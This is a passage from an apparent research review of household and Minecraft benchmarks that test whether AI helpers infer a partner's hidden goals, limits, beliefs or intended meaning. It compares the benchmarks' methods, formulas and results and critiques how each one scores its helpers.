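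One baseline was the best planner from the original Watch-And-Help, which pursued the single most probable goal. It fell further behind NOPA when the proposal network had only 300 training episodes and its guesses were less accurate. We would expect this if much of NOPA's advantage came from handling uncertainty well.

The researchers also tested their method with parts removed or replaced. Without inverse planning, the speedup dropped significantly, because the helper took longer to identify the goal. Drawing the proposals from a uniform distribution instead of the network made goal inference much worse. Leaving out the restoring term reduced the speedup only slightly, but the helper made 11.2% more unnecessary changes to the apartment.

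The empowerment helper came closest, among the helpers in the study, to acting without regard to its partner's goal. At every step, it drew random goals, planned for each, and chose the subgoal that came up most often in those plans. It produced only a small speedup, and the researchers concluded that effective help requires inferring the goal.

The result supports that conclusion, but a better goal-blind helper might have done more. This one looked for the most common subgoal rather than the one that saves the most steps on average. The way it drew its goals may also have hurt its performance. If it gave all 661 goals the same probability, about 95% of its draws would have been for the dishwasher or the fridge, only two of the five task types. A goal-blind helper that knew how often each task occurs and considered how many steps each errand takes would show more clearly how much of the benefit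 depends on watching the partner.

### MindZero and language models as goal guessers

In June 2026, *MindZero* applied language models to Online Watch-And-Help. It kept NOPA's method for choosing subgoals but replaced the goal inference with a model that takes a description of the apartment and the partner's actions and outputs several possible goals, each with a probability.

The researchers wanted to train the model without telling it anyone's true goal. They therefore rewarded it for guesses that explained what the partner had done:

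$$R = \sum_i q_i \log\big(P(a_{1:t} \mid m_i, s_{1:t})\, P(m_i)\big) - \sum_i q_i \log q_i$$

Here $m_i$ is one of the guesses and $q_i$ is the probability the model gives it. The first factor in the logarithm is how likely the partner's actions $a_{1:t}$ would be in the states $s_{1:t}$ if she had that goal. The second is how plausible the goal is to begin with. In the household tasks, a much larger language model estimated both. The last sum is the entropy of the guesses, which is higher when the model spreads its probability more evenly. For a fixed set of guesses, the reward is highest when each $q_i$ is proportional to the product of the two factors, which matches Bayes' rule.

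Without $P(m_i)$ in the reward, the model could list every object in the apartment as part of the goal, because such a goal would explain almost any action. The entropy term is there because the model tended to settle on one guess too early without it.

The training set had only 20 episodes, or 968 time steps, and the test set had 16. Both left out the snack task. The researchers trained three small models, and also tested each on multiple-choice questions about what a person in a simulated home wants or believes. The results were as follows:

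| Model | Speedup before training | Speedup after training | Correct answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.3% | 4.3% | 77.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.7% | 17.4% | 76.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.3% | 19.1% | 72.7% |

The model that was best at answering questions about its partner's mind was the worst at helping, and vice versa. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the smallest Llama first had to learn the format for listing goals from another model's mediocre guesses, and it seems to have learned the bad guesses too. Even so, the result is a good reason to measure help directly instead of relying on such questions.

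Among the larger models, which had no such training, Gemini-3-Flash achieved 17.7%, Qwen3-235B 12.3% and GPT-5.2 9.4%. A random-goal helper scored −2.2%. With so few test episodes, the difference between the trained Qwen3-4B and Gemini-3-Flash is too small to matter, and Gemini-3-Flash was slightly ahead when people played the partner. It is more impressive that a small model caught up with a large one after 20 episodes, without seeing any true goals.

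The larger models also had to answer without extended reasoning, because the helper needs a new guess at every step. The researchers left out *AutoToM* (2025) for the same reason. It is a slower method that decides for each question which of a person's mental states to model and how far back in time to look. Using Gemini-3-Flash, AutoToM answered 80.2% of the household questions correctly, more than any of the trained models.

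Removing parts of the method showed that the helper benefits from considering several possibilities. The speedup of the trained Qwen3-4B fell from 19.1% to 10.3% when it could make only one guess, and to 5.2% without the entropy term. Without the prior plausibility of goals, it fell only to 17.0%.

On the scale that *NOPA* uses, 19.1% is a speedup of 0.191, far below the earlier oracle's 1.29. The two numbers come from different episodes, so we can't simply divide one by the other. *MindZero* has no oracle of its own and doesn't compare its models with NOPA's original goal inference or with a goal-blind helper. We therefore don't know how much of the goal gap it closes, or whether the language models are better than the network they replaced. (The main text also says that training and testing used different apartments, but the appendix lists one apartment under both.)

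### Whether the helper can see inside the fridge

*NOPA* says that both agents in the benchmark can see the entire state of the world and leaves partial observation to future work, but *MindZero* lists partial observation among the difficulties of the household task.

In *MindZero*, the helper can see all the objects, and only the goal is hidden. The researchers convert each household scene into text for the model, and the paper's example lists what is in the fridge, the microwave and every kitchen cabinet before the partner has touched anything. The partner may see less. In the trial with people, for instance, the screen showed the player one room at a time, so "partially observable" may describe the partner's situation better than the helper's.

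What the partner can see also affects how much her actions reveal. If she knows where everything is, walking to a cabinet that contains only forks shows that she wants a fork, but otherwise she may be looking for a plate. NOPA's early inference from the walk to the dishwasher relies on her knowing what is inside. A helper for someone who is still searching would have to infer what she believes as well as what she wants.

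*From Assumptions to Actions* (2026) describes a third version of the benchmark, Communicative Watch-And-Help, in which the agents receive a common goal and can send each other short messages. They see the objects in a room when they enter it, but they have to open containers to look inside. This version tests coordination rather than goal inference, by measuring how well the agents share information and divide the search.

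| Version | Partner's goal | Objects | Evidence about the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch-And-Help | hidden from the helper | partly hidden | a full demonstration beforehand |
| Online Watch-And-Help | hidden from the helper | visible to the helper | the partner's actions during the task |
| Communicative Watch-And-Help | known to both | partly hidden | none needed |

Of the three, only the online version makes the helper choose between acting now and learning more about the goal. The task takes place in an apartment where the helper never has to look for anything.

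## Household tests that hide abilities, beliefs and wishes

In Online Watch-And-Help, the helper has to find out which objects the partner wants and where they should go. People at home differ in other ways that matter to a helper. One person can't reach the top shelf, another doesn't know where the plates are, and a third asks only for "that one". Someone with dementia may pick up a fork when she needs a spoon. Six newer benchmarks hide facts like these from the helper. A good test would expose a helper that handles objects competently but misreads the person, and only some of the six would.

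### Leaving people what they can do themselves

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Smart Help* that a helper that takes over everything can hurt a person's self-esteem. They built a test in which the helper should do only what its partner can't. The partner makes breakfast, makes coffee or tidies up in a simulated kitchen, following an expert plan based on complete information. She may have one limitation, on how high she can reach, how much she can lift, or whether she can open, close or switch things on or off. The helper gets a symbolic description of whatever is in view, including her last action and whether it worked. It doesn't see her abilities or her current goal, such as getting a potato into the microwave.

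In training, the helper earns 20 points for completing one of her goals but loses 30 if she could have done it herself. For example, if she can't open the microwave, the helper should open it and leave the potato to her. The penalty is a proxy for her feelings, which nobody measured.

The tests took place in ten new kitchens, with a limit of 30 steps, and included only partners who couldn't finish alone. The helping rate is how often the helper helped when the partner needed it. Helping necessity is the share of the helper's completed goals that the partner couldn't have completed herself, with failed tasks counting as zero.

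| Helper | Tasks completed | Helping necessity | Helping rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner with a random goal | 4.3% | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| Planner with an inferred goal | 17.8% | 0.266 | 0.328 |
| Planner with the true goal | 59.3% | 0.610 | 0.678 |
| Trained helper, no penalty | 48.8% | 0.455 | 0.496 |
| Trained helper, penalty added late in training | 48.3% | 0.498 | 0.506 |

The three planners use the same kind of search with different goals, so knowing what the partner wants matters here. The inferred goals helped surprisingly little, given that the network that inferred them was 83.6% accurate. That figure may overstate the network's ability, because in about a third of the recorded clips the helper never saw the partner and the correct answer was "none".

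The last two rows show why counting completed tasks isn't enough. The two trained helpers completed almost the same number, but the one with the penalty left slightly more to the partner. There is a problem with the measure of this difference, helping necessity. If failed tasks count as zero, it can't be higher than the share of tasks completed, yet it is in three of the five rows, so Cao and colleagues must have calculated it in some other way.

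### Carrying the wrong things quickly

*Constrained Human-AI Cooperation* (CHAIC; Du, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) also hides the partner's limits, but its helper has to work from camera images. The partner may be a child who can't reach above 1.5 metres, a wheelchair user, a frail person, or someone pushing a bicycle with a child in tow. The partner knows which objects to collect, usually about ten and mostly from one category such as fruit, and follows handwritten rules to find them and take them to one place. Actions beyond the partner's ability often fail, which gives a watching helper a clue about those limits.

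The benchmark has three main measures:

- **Transport rate** is the share of the wanted objects that the pair delivers in time.
- **Efficiency improvement** is the change in transport rate due to the helper, divided by the higher of the two rates, with and without help.
- **Goal inference accuracy** is the share of the objects delivered by the helper that the partner wanted.

If the partner delivers 30% of the objects alone and 60% with help, the efficiency improvement is $(60-30)/60 = 0.5$. If the partner delivers 60% alone and 30% with help, it is −0.5. Efficiency improvement therefore weights gains and losses equally, unlike speedup.

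The table averages results over seven of the eight tasks. It leaves out the furniture task, in which everything goes onto a truck and there is no goal to infer.

| Helper | Transport rate | Goal inference accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | – |
| Random | 37% | 26% |
| Rule-based planner | 48% | 25% |
| GPT-4o with camera images | 46% | 40% |
| GPT-4 with an action-recognition model | 51% | 40% |
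| Oracle | 66% | 89% |

The random helper picks any valid plan, such as exploring or fetching an object. The rule-based planner also chooses objects without regard to the partner, so it brings the right ones no more often than the random helper does. But it uses containers, fills both hands and allows enough time for the walk back. About three quarters of what it delivers is unwanted, yet it achieves 44% of the oracle's improvement over no help. Unwanted objects take up the helper's time but don't directly lower the transport rate, although in a real home somebody would have to put them back.

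This planner is a good helper that doesn't know the goal, and the oracle follows the same rules with the true goal. The GPT-4 helper closed $(51-48)/(66-48)$, or about 17%, of the goal gap between them. The true share may be higher, because the oracle also recognises every object perfectly. In the shopping task, GPT-4 closed 75% of the gap. Its instructions there included a hint that the partner was collecting things of the same kind, and the shops sold only three kinds. With 12 test episodes per task, most of its other gains over the planner were too small to distinguish from chance.

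The transport rate doesn't reliably test whether the helper notices the partner's limits either. In one task, obstacles block a wheelchair user, who delivers only 7% of the objects alone. It would be sensible to clear her path first, but the language-model helpers often ignored the obstacles and carried objects themselves. The planner that paid no attention to her achieved a rate of 44%, the best of any helper except the oracle.

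Du and colleagues also tried the Smart Help method. Its model of the partner predicted her immediate goal with 93% accuracy, but in five of the eight tasks she did worse with this helper than alone. The simulator was so slow that the helper trained for only 10,000 steps per task. It seems to have learned to predict her goals reasonably well but not to help her reach them, the opposite of the planner's failing.

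### Telling people what they need to know

The partner may also have false or incomplete beliefs about where things are. In *GOMA* (Ying, Jha and colleagues, 2024), the helper can correct them, but every message has a cost. The helper keeps track of what it knows, what its partner probably knows and what she probably wants. It then estimates how much a fact $x$ would change her plan:

$$R(\text{tell } x) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_H^{+x} \,\|\, \pi_H\big) - C$$

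Here $\pi_H$ is the helper's prediction of what she will do next, $\pi_H^{+x}$ is the prediction if she knew $x$, and $C$ is the penalty for speaking. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the two predictions differ. The helper scores questions the same way, using the change in its own plan, and stays silent if no message scores above zero.

Suppose she needs a plate and opens the fridge, but the plates are on the coffee table. If the helper assigns a 10% chance to her going to the table next, and a 100% chance if she knew where the plates were, the divergence is $\ln(1/0.1) \approx 2.3$. If the first chance is 90% instead, the divergence is only about 0.1. With an invented threshold of 0.5, the helper speaks only in the first case. This rule measures how much her plan changes, not how many steps she saves, so the helper may tell her about a plate that is no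 closer than the one she was about to find.

One experiment used a version of *Overcooked* in which the cooks know the recipe but work in separate rooms and have to time their work so that the food doesn't get cold. GOMA achieved a speedup of 0.45. The total cost, which counts steps, messages and cold food, was 58.1 for GOMA, 65.1 for a silent helper, and 72.0 for a helper that reported every finished subgoal and regularly asked for news.

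The other experiment hides the goal as well. In VirtualHome, the simulated partner asks for help with part of her task, and the helper infers the rest from her words and actions. Over 25 scenarios, GOMA had a speedup of 0.56. One comparison helper talked without considering her goal, mentioning random objects she didn't know about. It sent 5.4 messages on average and did slightly better than a silent helper because it occasionally mentioned something useful.

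This advantage disappeared with real people. Twelve participants each did five trials, one alone and one with each of four helpers. They stopped paying attention to the talkative helper after it sent too many irrelevant messages, a problem that can't show up in tests where a simulated partner reads every message with equal care.

Participants rated GOMA highest on helpfulness, understanding of their goal, and useful and concise communication. CoELA, a helper based on a language model, inferred goals by the same method, but people thought only GOMA understood theirs. When asked to find a fork, CoELA reported the fork it had found but didn't mention the objects the other person was looking for. People's ratings of understanding therefore depend on what the helper does with its guess, which is also what matters to them. Ying and colleagues didn't include a helper that knew the true goal, so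 we can't tell how much wrong guesses made the help worse.

### Working out what "that one" means

People often leave out what they think is obvious when they ask for something. In an example from *HandMeThat* (Wan, Mao and Tenenbaum, 2023), someone takes fruit out of the fridge, puts it on the counter, and asks for "that one on the table". She means the knife, because she is about to slice the fruit.

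The benchmark presents such scenes as text, with more than 200 movable objects in a typical home. The helper first sees part of the partner's work, then gets her request. It has 40 actions to do what she meant. It earns 100 points for success and loses one point per action.

The simulated partner knows her goal and acts on an optimal plan until she needs help. She then picks a useful request and looks for a short way to put it, reasoning about how a sensible listener would understand her. The tasks have four levels:

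| Level | What the helper needs to work out | People | Rule-based helper | Neural network | Network told exactly what she meant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the literal meaning | 92% | 95% | 22% | 26% |
| 2 | her goal as well | 80% | 28% | 7% | 13% |
| 3 | also why she chose those words | 36% | 12% | 4% | 14% |
| 4 | more than her words and actions reveal | 16% | 18% | 6% | 15% |

These success rates apply when the helper can see every object. People played the helper in 25 episodes per level and could choose only one object.

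The rule-based helper has the exact logical form of the request and a planner to carry it out. When the request is ambiguous, it guesses that the partner wants the same kind of thing she has already handled. It does as well as people when the words are clear, but much worse when it has to consider her goal. For example, when she wanted the knife she had handled only fruit, so the helper would guess that she wanted more fruit.

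The neural network's low scores are weaker evidence about how well it understood its partner. It usually failed even when the researchers told it what the partner meant, so it couldn't reliably do the task itself. A helper that knows what the partner means but fails to deliver the object gets the same score as one that confidently brings the wrong thing. There is also little penalty for bringing a wrong object beyond the actions it uses. A successful errand typically takes four or five actions, which leaves time to try several objects.

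Some tasks at levels 3 and 4 are impossible to solve reliably. At level 3, the design causes this unintentionally, because the partner chooses her words as if the helper already knew her goal. For example, if she wants fruit and a drink for a picnic but has only handled fruit, her actions don't show whether she wants milk or juice. Wan and colleagues released a second version with simpler goals and better-chosen stopping points. With a limited view of the home, people's success rate rose from 52% to 80% at level 2 and from 20% to 40% at level 3.

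If a request remains ambiguous, it makes sense for the agent to ask a clarifying question. The environment allows this, but the researchers disabled such questions because the models they tested couldn't ask any.

### A language model in the role of the user

In *Communication-Efficient Desire Alignment for Proactive Embodied Human–Agent Interaction*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a home simulation called HA-Desire to test whether a helper can learn a user's tastes, so that she doesn't have to explain them every day. A language model plays the user, choosing what she wants based on her values and speaking for her in ordinary, often vague language. The helper can't see her preferences, but it meets her repeatedly and can use what it learned earlier.

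The benchmark measures both task success and the efficiency of the interaction. A helper that asked about every detail might complete its tasks but do less well on efficiency. The researchers' method, FAMER, stores information relevant to the user's goals, reasons about what she wants, and tries to avoid unnecessary questions. It scored better than existing methods on both measures across several household tasks and language models.

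Unlike the rule-based partner in CHAIC, a partner played by a language model can refer to something indirectly, answer a question that no programmer anticipated, and behave differently from one user to the next. Du and colleagues suggest using language models to remedy the CHAIC partner's lack of variety.

But researchers also give up some control when a language model plays the user. With a planner in that role, they can often calculate how likely an action is under each goal, and so how much a perfect observer could have inferred. This is much harder with a language model, so when the helper misreads the user, it can be unclear whether the helper made a mistake or the user acted out of character. It helps to store the user's preferences separately and score the outcome against that record, so that the score doesn't change if the model revises the preferences to suit the helper.

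The user and the helper may also understand each other too easily if the same model, or a similar one, plays both. They could share assumptions about what a vague remark means, much as self-play agents in Overcooked share private habits. Testing the helper with users played by several different models would reveal some of this, but not a shortcoming common to all of them, such as being more patient than people. The participants in GOMA's study ignored a helper that talked too much, but a language model may keep answering politely unless it is instructed to get annoyed.

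### When actions don't show what someone wants

The helpers described so far mostly treat a person's actions as a sign of what she wants. That can fail if she has dementia or another cognitive impairment. In an example from *HelpMeOut* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a woman making instant coffee takes a fork to add the sugar and forgets to stir. A helper that relied on her actions alone might conclude that she wanted a fork.

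HelpMeOut has 20,000 episodes based on 50 types of everyday task, 12,000 of them with errors. The simulated person starts with a correct plan, and a program adds mistakes at rates based on clinical studies. A subgoal is more likely to drop out the later it comes in the plan:

$$u_k = \theta_{\text{goal}}(1-\theta_{\text{decay}})^k + \epsilon_k$$

Here $u_k$ is how strongly the person keeps subgoal $k$ in mind, and $\epsilon_k$ is random variation. She forgets the subgoal if $u_k$ falls below a threshold. For an impaired person, $\theta_{\text{goal}}$ is 0.48 and $\theta_{\text{decay}}$ is 0.20, so each subgoal is on average 20% weaker than the one before. She may also use the wrong object, repeat an action or do things in the wrong order.

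The AI agent only watches. It knows the name of the task and the initial scene, and sees the person's actions one at a time. At each step, it estimates the probability that an error has just become visible and lists the types of error that have happened so far. It is scored on whether it recognises episodes with errors, finds the right step, reports the error in time and identifies its type.

On a set of 60 episodes, people raised their first alarm at the right step in 73% of the episodes where an error occurred before the end. Larger language models that could reason before answering, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did so in 42% to 50%. They also raised false alarms in 30% to 77% of the correct episodes, compared with 17% for people. The best specially trained network had fewer false alarms, 12% on the full test set of 500 episodes, but missed about half of the errors that occurred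 before the end. When the error was using a wrong object or tool, it never raised the alarm at the right step, so it would probably have missed the fork.

A planning program with access to the formal goal was even worse at timing its alarms. It raised an alarm when the person's actions made the shortest remaining plan longer, when an action was impossible, or when the task ended unfinished. Its first alarm came at the right step in only 5% of the episodes with an earlier error, and it gave false alarms in 62% of the correct episodes. People don't always take the shortest route, even when nothing is wrong.

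Two clinical experts found most of the generated errors plausible, but no patients took part. The benchmark also doesn't let the AI intervene. Wang and colleagues point out that false alarms can undermine a person's autonomy and trust, while a missed error could leave the stove on, but neither consequence affects the score.

### Competent but wrong about the person

HandMeThat gives the clearest evidence of misread requests, because its first two levels separate carrying out a request from understanding it. A helper that does well at level 1 but badly at level 2 can carry out requests but can't work out what the person is trying to do. A helper that fails both levels, like the neural network, first needs to learn how to carry out requests.

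CHAIC exposes the same fault only through goal inference accuracy. The planner that ignores its partner has a higher transport rate than GPT-4o, although GPT-4o chooses the right objects more often. Subtracting points for each unwanted object would make the main score a better test. HA-Desire could also expose a helper that treats every user the same, if the users want different things and success means satisfying each user's own preferences.

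Smart Help can identify a helper that takes over too much, but it assumes that people want to do everything they can do themselves. Someone who is tired may want help with a job she could manage, and someone else may prefer to struggle with a lid for a while before getting help. A helper that misjudged either of them could still get a perfect score. HelpMeOut can show that an agent misunderstands what is happening, but not whether the agent would know what to do about it.

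GOMA's step counts can show that a helper brought up the wrong things, but they might miss a helper that has the wrong idea and stays silent. GOMA also asked people in a study whether the helper understood their goal. HandMeThat and HelpMeOut instead had people play the helper, which gives a useful standard for the AI but doesn't show how it feels to be helped.

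## Minecraft building from spoken or written instructions

In a family of tasks set in Minecraft, a video game about placing and removing blocks, the partner is an architect who can see the plan of a structure but can't touch the blocks. The helper is a builder who can place and remove blocks but can't see the plan. The goal is as well hidden from the helper as in Online Watch-And-Help, but the architect spends the whole episode trying to explain all of it, whereas the simulated person in HandMeThat leaves out much of what she means.

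### From recorded conversations to a Minecraft assistant

Narayan-Chen, Jayannavar and Hockenmaier designed the task for *Collaborative Dialogue in Minecraft* (2019) and recorded people in both roles, architect and builder. The build region is 11 cells long, 11 wide and 9 high, and the builder starts with 20 blocks in each of six colours. The architect can watch the builder and walk around the structure. The players communicate only by typed chat, and the later tasks also use text, so none of these tasks tests whether a helper can follow speech. The game ends when the structure matches the plan, regardless of where it stands in the region or which way it faces.

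The Minecraft Dialogue Corpus contains 509 games played by 40 volunteers. The games used 150 structures with an average of 23.5 blocks, and took about eight and a half minutes each. The architect typed an average of 22.5 messages per game and the builder 8.2. Many instructions depended on where the builder was standing or what they had just done, such as "two more in the same direction". Others used a comparison, such as "a heart that looks diseased". More than half of the structures included floating blocks. A Minecraft block has to touch something when a player places it, but it stays up if the player then removes the support. An experienced builder can follow an instruction to make a floating yellow block without being told about the support, but a novice may not know how.

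Gray, Srinet and colleagues (2019) released *CraftAssist*, a bot that carries out players' requests in Minecraft. It has no built-in objective or reward, so the players decide what they want and judge whether they got it. *Why Build an Assistant in Minecraft?* (2019) argues that researchers should use the regularities of the game to make learning from language easier. CraftAssist is closer to everyday assistance than copying a plan is, but helpers are hard to compare without a fixed goal. It has been more influential as a source of tools and data. The organisers of the IGLU competitions collected instructions with its software, and the Minecraft Building Assistance Game takes its houses from CraftAssist data.

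### The IGLU competitions

IGLU stands for Interactive Grounded Language Understanding. It ran in 2021 and 2022 at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Kiseleva, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Grounded Language Understanding in a Collaborative Environment*, describe the first competition, which had a "silent builder" track. The builder read a conversation between two people and had to reproduce what they had built, without asking anything. The organisers thought a builder that could ask questions would be too difficult and left it for later. (A separate track for AI architects attracted no entry that beat the baseline.)

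The winning builder had a completion score of 0.365, where 1 is a perfect copy, and the runner-up had 0.34. The winner acted almost at random, except that it mostly used the colours mentioned in the chat. In *IGLU 2022*, their plan for the second competition, the organisers concluded that the scoring had favoured random behaviour because it counted the best moment of an episode instead of the end (Kiseleva, Skrynnik and colleagues, 2022). The new score used only the final state.

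In 2022, the builder started from a partly finished structure. It saw a 64-by-64-pixel first-person image, a compass, the number of blocks it had left and the conversation. It could turn its camera and choose among 14 other actions: do nothing, step in one of four directions, jump, place a block, break one, or pick one of six colours.

*IDAT* (Mohanty, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2024) describes two datasets. The smaller has 127 complete games, with 811 instructions and 126 clarifying questions. For the larger, a crowdsourcing worker built whatever they liked for one minute and then wrote instructions for it. A second worker either followed the instructions or marked them as unclear and asked a question. This produced 8,136 instructions, of which 1,056 (13%) were unclear. For example, one instruction was to place four blocks to the east of the highest block, and the second worker asked which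 colour. Each exchange is a single turn, so it ends with the question.

To score a structure, the program compares the changes the builder made with the changes it should have made. It tries four rotations and every horizontal shift, and keeps the alignment in which the most changes agree. The score is then

$$F_1 = \frac{2N_{\text{right}}}{N_{\text{wanted}} + N_{\text{made}}}$$

where $N_{\text{wanted}}$ is the number of changes the builder should have made, $N_{\text{made}}$ is the number it did make, and $N_{\text{right}}$ is the number that agree. Both missing and extra blocks lower the score.

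Questions had a separate track with two parts. First, a program had to decide whether an instruction needed a question. The organisers calculated an F1 score for the clear instructions and another for the unclear ones, then averaged them. Second, the program had to rank a pool of questions that people had written. The score for this part was the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right question always comes first and ½ if it always comes second. Kiseleva, Skrynnik and colleagues (2023) give the results in their retrospective on the second competition:

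| Task | Baseline | Overall winner |
|---|---|---|
| Build the structure | 0.150 | 0.254 |
| Decide when to ask | 0.732 | 0.751 |
| Choose what to ask | 0.341 | 0.596 |

Misunderstood instructions explain only part of the very low building scores. The baseline used a language model to turn the instructions into a list of blocks, and a second agent to walk around and place them. In an early test where this second agent knew the target structure from the start, it got single blocks right almost 90% of the time but finished only 25% of whole structures. The team in second place replaced the language model. The new model scored 0.95 instead of 0.3 on a measure of how closely the block commands matched the correct ones, though the 0.95 is probably too high because the validation data included altered copies of training examples. Even so, the building score rose only from 0.150 to 0.178.

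Mohanty and colleagues also ran 45 comparisons in which people played with two of three builders and chose the better one. None of the builders completed a task. The competition winner won 17 of its 30 comparisons and the baseline won 15 of 28, both close to the half expected by chance. They see some agreement between people's preferences and the automatic scores, but the baseline beat the second-placed builder nine times to six despite its lower score.

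### What a question is worth

Suppose that an architect types, "Make a row of three red blocks and put two blue ones on the end." She might want the blue blocks stacked on top of the last red one, or she might want them on the ground, making the row five blocks long. No rotation or horizontal shift turns one structure into the other. If the two are equally likely, the IGLU formula gives the following scores:

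| What the builder does | Blue on top wanted | Longer row wanted | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places only the red blocks | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Guesses that blue goes on top | 1 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Builds both versions together | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Asks, then builds | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A wrong guess still gets three of the five blocks right, so it scores $6/10$. If the builder has a 50% chance of guessing right, asking first raises the average score by 0.20, from 0.80 to 1. If the builder is already 90% sure, guessing averages 0.96, so asking adds only 0.04.

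The third row shows a weakness in the scoring. A builder that can't decide between two places scores best on average by putting blue blocks in both, because two extra blocks lower the score less than an even chance of getting two wrong, yet no architect would accept the result. If only an exact copy counted, building both would score 0, guessing would average 0.5, and asking a question would add 0.5 to that average.

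Some questions can't improve the builder's score under this formula. If the architect doesn't say where to put the row, the builder has no reason to ask, because the program shifts the row to wherever it fits best. Yet direction and orientation were among the main things IGLU's workers asked about, along with colour, the number of blocks, and which existing blocks to change.

The competition didn't measure a question's value this way, because the program that asked questions never built anything and the builder couldn't ask any.

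### When to ask and what to ask

IGLU's results on when to ask for clarification look better than its results on building, but a passable score was easier to get. A program that called every instruction clear would score about 0.47, the baseline scored 0.732, and the best of the three leading teams reached only 0.766. There may not be much room for improvement, because people disagree about which instructions are unclear. When three annotators judged 100 of the instructions again, their agreement was only fair.

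A builder can also use signs of its own confusion to decide when to ask a question. Mehta, Teruel and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Grounded Language Understanding in a Collaborative Environment by Interacting with Agents*, trained a language model to predict which blocks to place, with no walking involved. They gave it four kinds of hint: the region to build in, the number of blocks, the direction in which to move its first attempt, or the number of blocks it had got wrong. The model could also generate these hints itself. If one of its own hints greatly changed the number of blocks it placed, this counted as a sign of confusion, and the model asked about the subject of that hint. For example, if the hint was about the region, it asked which part of the grid to use.

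The questions barely helped. Instructions called for 3.40 blocks on average, of which the model got 1.26 right without help and 1.29 when it could ask a question and receive a correct answer. It did much better, at 1.74, when it gave itself a hint about direction instead of asking. But those hints were right only 30% of the time, and random guessing among the four directions would be right 25% of the time, so the improvement probably didn't come from the information in them. The test for confusion may also have been too narrow, because a builder can be sure that it needs three blocks without knowing where they go.

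Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025), in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, compared language models with the human builders in 100 conversations from the Minecraft Dialogue Corpus. The human builders almost never asked about phrases that could refer to more than one thing, such as "the previous one". In one game, the architect asked for "the same thing on the other side", and the builder went ahead, then had to make extensive changes. A language model shown the same conversation asked whether it should mirror the blocks. In general, the models asked more about ambiguous phrases, while people asked more about the task itself. Models that reasoned before answering asked more questions, and more relevant ones.

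The row of blocks suggests why people guess, even though the models may seem more careful. A wrong guess there takes four moves to fix, two to remove the blue blocks and two to put them in the right place, plus a short message from the architect. Since the guess is right half of the time, guessing takes an average of two moves and half a message. Asking always takes two messages, and the architect has to stop to type the answer. When mistakes are this easy to undo, guessing and watching for a correction can be more considerate than asking. A test that counts only whether a helper noticed the ambiguity would not capture this.

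Newer work combines asking and building in one game. In *CRAFT* (2026), three directors each see one side of the target, and a single builder has to combine what they say. The targets have 21 to 25 blocks, and a game lasts 20 turns. *ECHO* (2026) uses this game to test a way of training language models to seek information. The builder may ask a question when it can't tell which move the directors mean. The main part of its reward is how much closer its moves bring the structure to the target, so a question raises this part only if it leads to better building. The builder chooses from a list of up to eight legal moves, so it doesn't have to work out every possible reading of a sentence.

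### Language models as builders

Another way to test a builder is to stop a recorded game just before a person places or removes blocks, and have a model predict what the person did. *BAP v2* (Jayannavar, Ren and colleagues, 2025) improved this test with cleaner data and a fairer F1 score. Its best model, a version of Llama trained on both human and synthetic conversations, scored 53.0 out of 100, about six points above the previous best. The main difficulty was spatial reasoning, such as working out which cell is "to your left" when the builder keeps turning around. Models trained only on the human conversations did worse on the synthetic ones, even though these were simpler. This suggests they had learned how people in the corpus tend to build without properly learning what the spatial words mean.

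Those results are nearly two years old, and the strongest models have since become much better at building. *LMBuild* (October 2026) found that GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 performed about equally well on many measures of generating 3D structures. Making a structure that holds together and looks right is no longer the main difficulty. But a model that builds well may still fail to find out which building a particular person has in mind. *MineCEraft* (2026), which tests language models as construction engineers, instructs the model to start building immediately and not to ask about dimensions or location. A model could do very well on that test without detecting that a request had two meanings.

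### Building before being told

These tasks can be modeled as assistance games in which the architect's actions are messages and the builder can update its belief about the plan by Bayes' rule. The messages are unusually direct evidence of the plan, because the architect types "now a yellow 6" to tell the builder what she wants. In the simulated homes, the partner picks up a fork because she needs it, and anything the helper learns from this is incidental. When a builder fails, it has usually misunderstood the architect, missed an ambiguity or made a mistake with the blocks. A builder that succeeds can follow her instructions, but it may still be unable to help someone who is too busy to explain.

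People playing the builder sometimes did more than they were told. One wrote, "I think I know what you want. Let me try," and went on building. Madge and colleagues found that others interrupted the architect to ask whether to repeat a pattern or build the same thing on the other side. These builders were guessing the rest of the plan from the part already there, and helping without being asked requires the same kind of goal inference.

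The automatic scores rarely reward building ahead of the instructions. In IGLU's 2022 building track, the target includes only the blocks that the current instructions cover. If they call for five blocks on the left and the builder also adds the matching five on the right that the architect was about to request, its score falls from 1 to $10/15$, or 0.67. In *BAP v2*, building ahead improves a model's score only where the human builder also did so. In a complete game, building ahead could save time and typing, but a builder that waited for every instruction could still finish the structure.

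The architect can't place blocks herself, so the builder never sees her build anything. If she stopped typing halfway through, the builder would have only her earlier messages and the unfinished structure to work from.

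## Building a house whose plan the helper cannot see

In the Minecraft Building Assistance Game, the partner has the plan and builds alongside the helper, but neither can type or speak. The helper has to work out the rest of the house from the blocks the partner places and breaks. Most of what the helper can do is build ahead of the partner, which usually lowered the score in the tasks where an architect typed instructions.

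### The grid, the houses and the score

Laidlaw and colleagues set the game in a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, each holding one of ten block types, including air. At every step, each player can do nothing, move in one of six directions, place a block or break one. The researchers count more than 20,000 possible actions. Placing blocks accounts for 11,000 of them (ten types in 1,100 cells) and breaking blocks for 1,100, so the total seems to include another 11,000 for handing a block to the other player. Few of these actions are possible at any moment because players can only reach nearby cells. An episode lasts up to 1,500 steps.

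Both players see the whole grid, including who last changed each cell. The helper can therefore distinguish its partner's blocks, which are evidence about the plan, from its own. The goal network in *NOPA* couldn't make this distinction.

The plans are houses from the CraftAssist data, some scaled down to fit. The researchers kept separate houses for training and testing, so a helper can't do well by memorising them. They estimate that there are around $10^{400}$ possible plans, but most of those must look nothing like houses, and help is possible only because real houses are regular. If every cell of the plan were random, the helper would learn only about the cells its partner had already filled, which need no more work.

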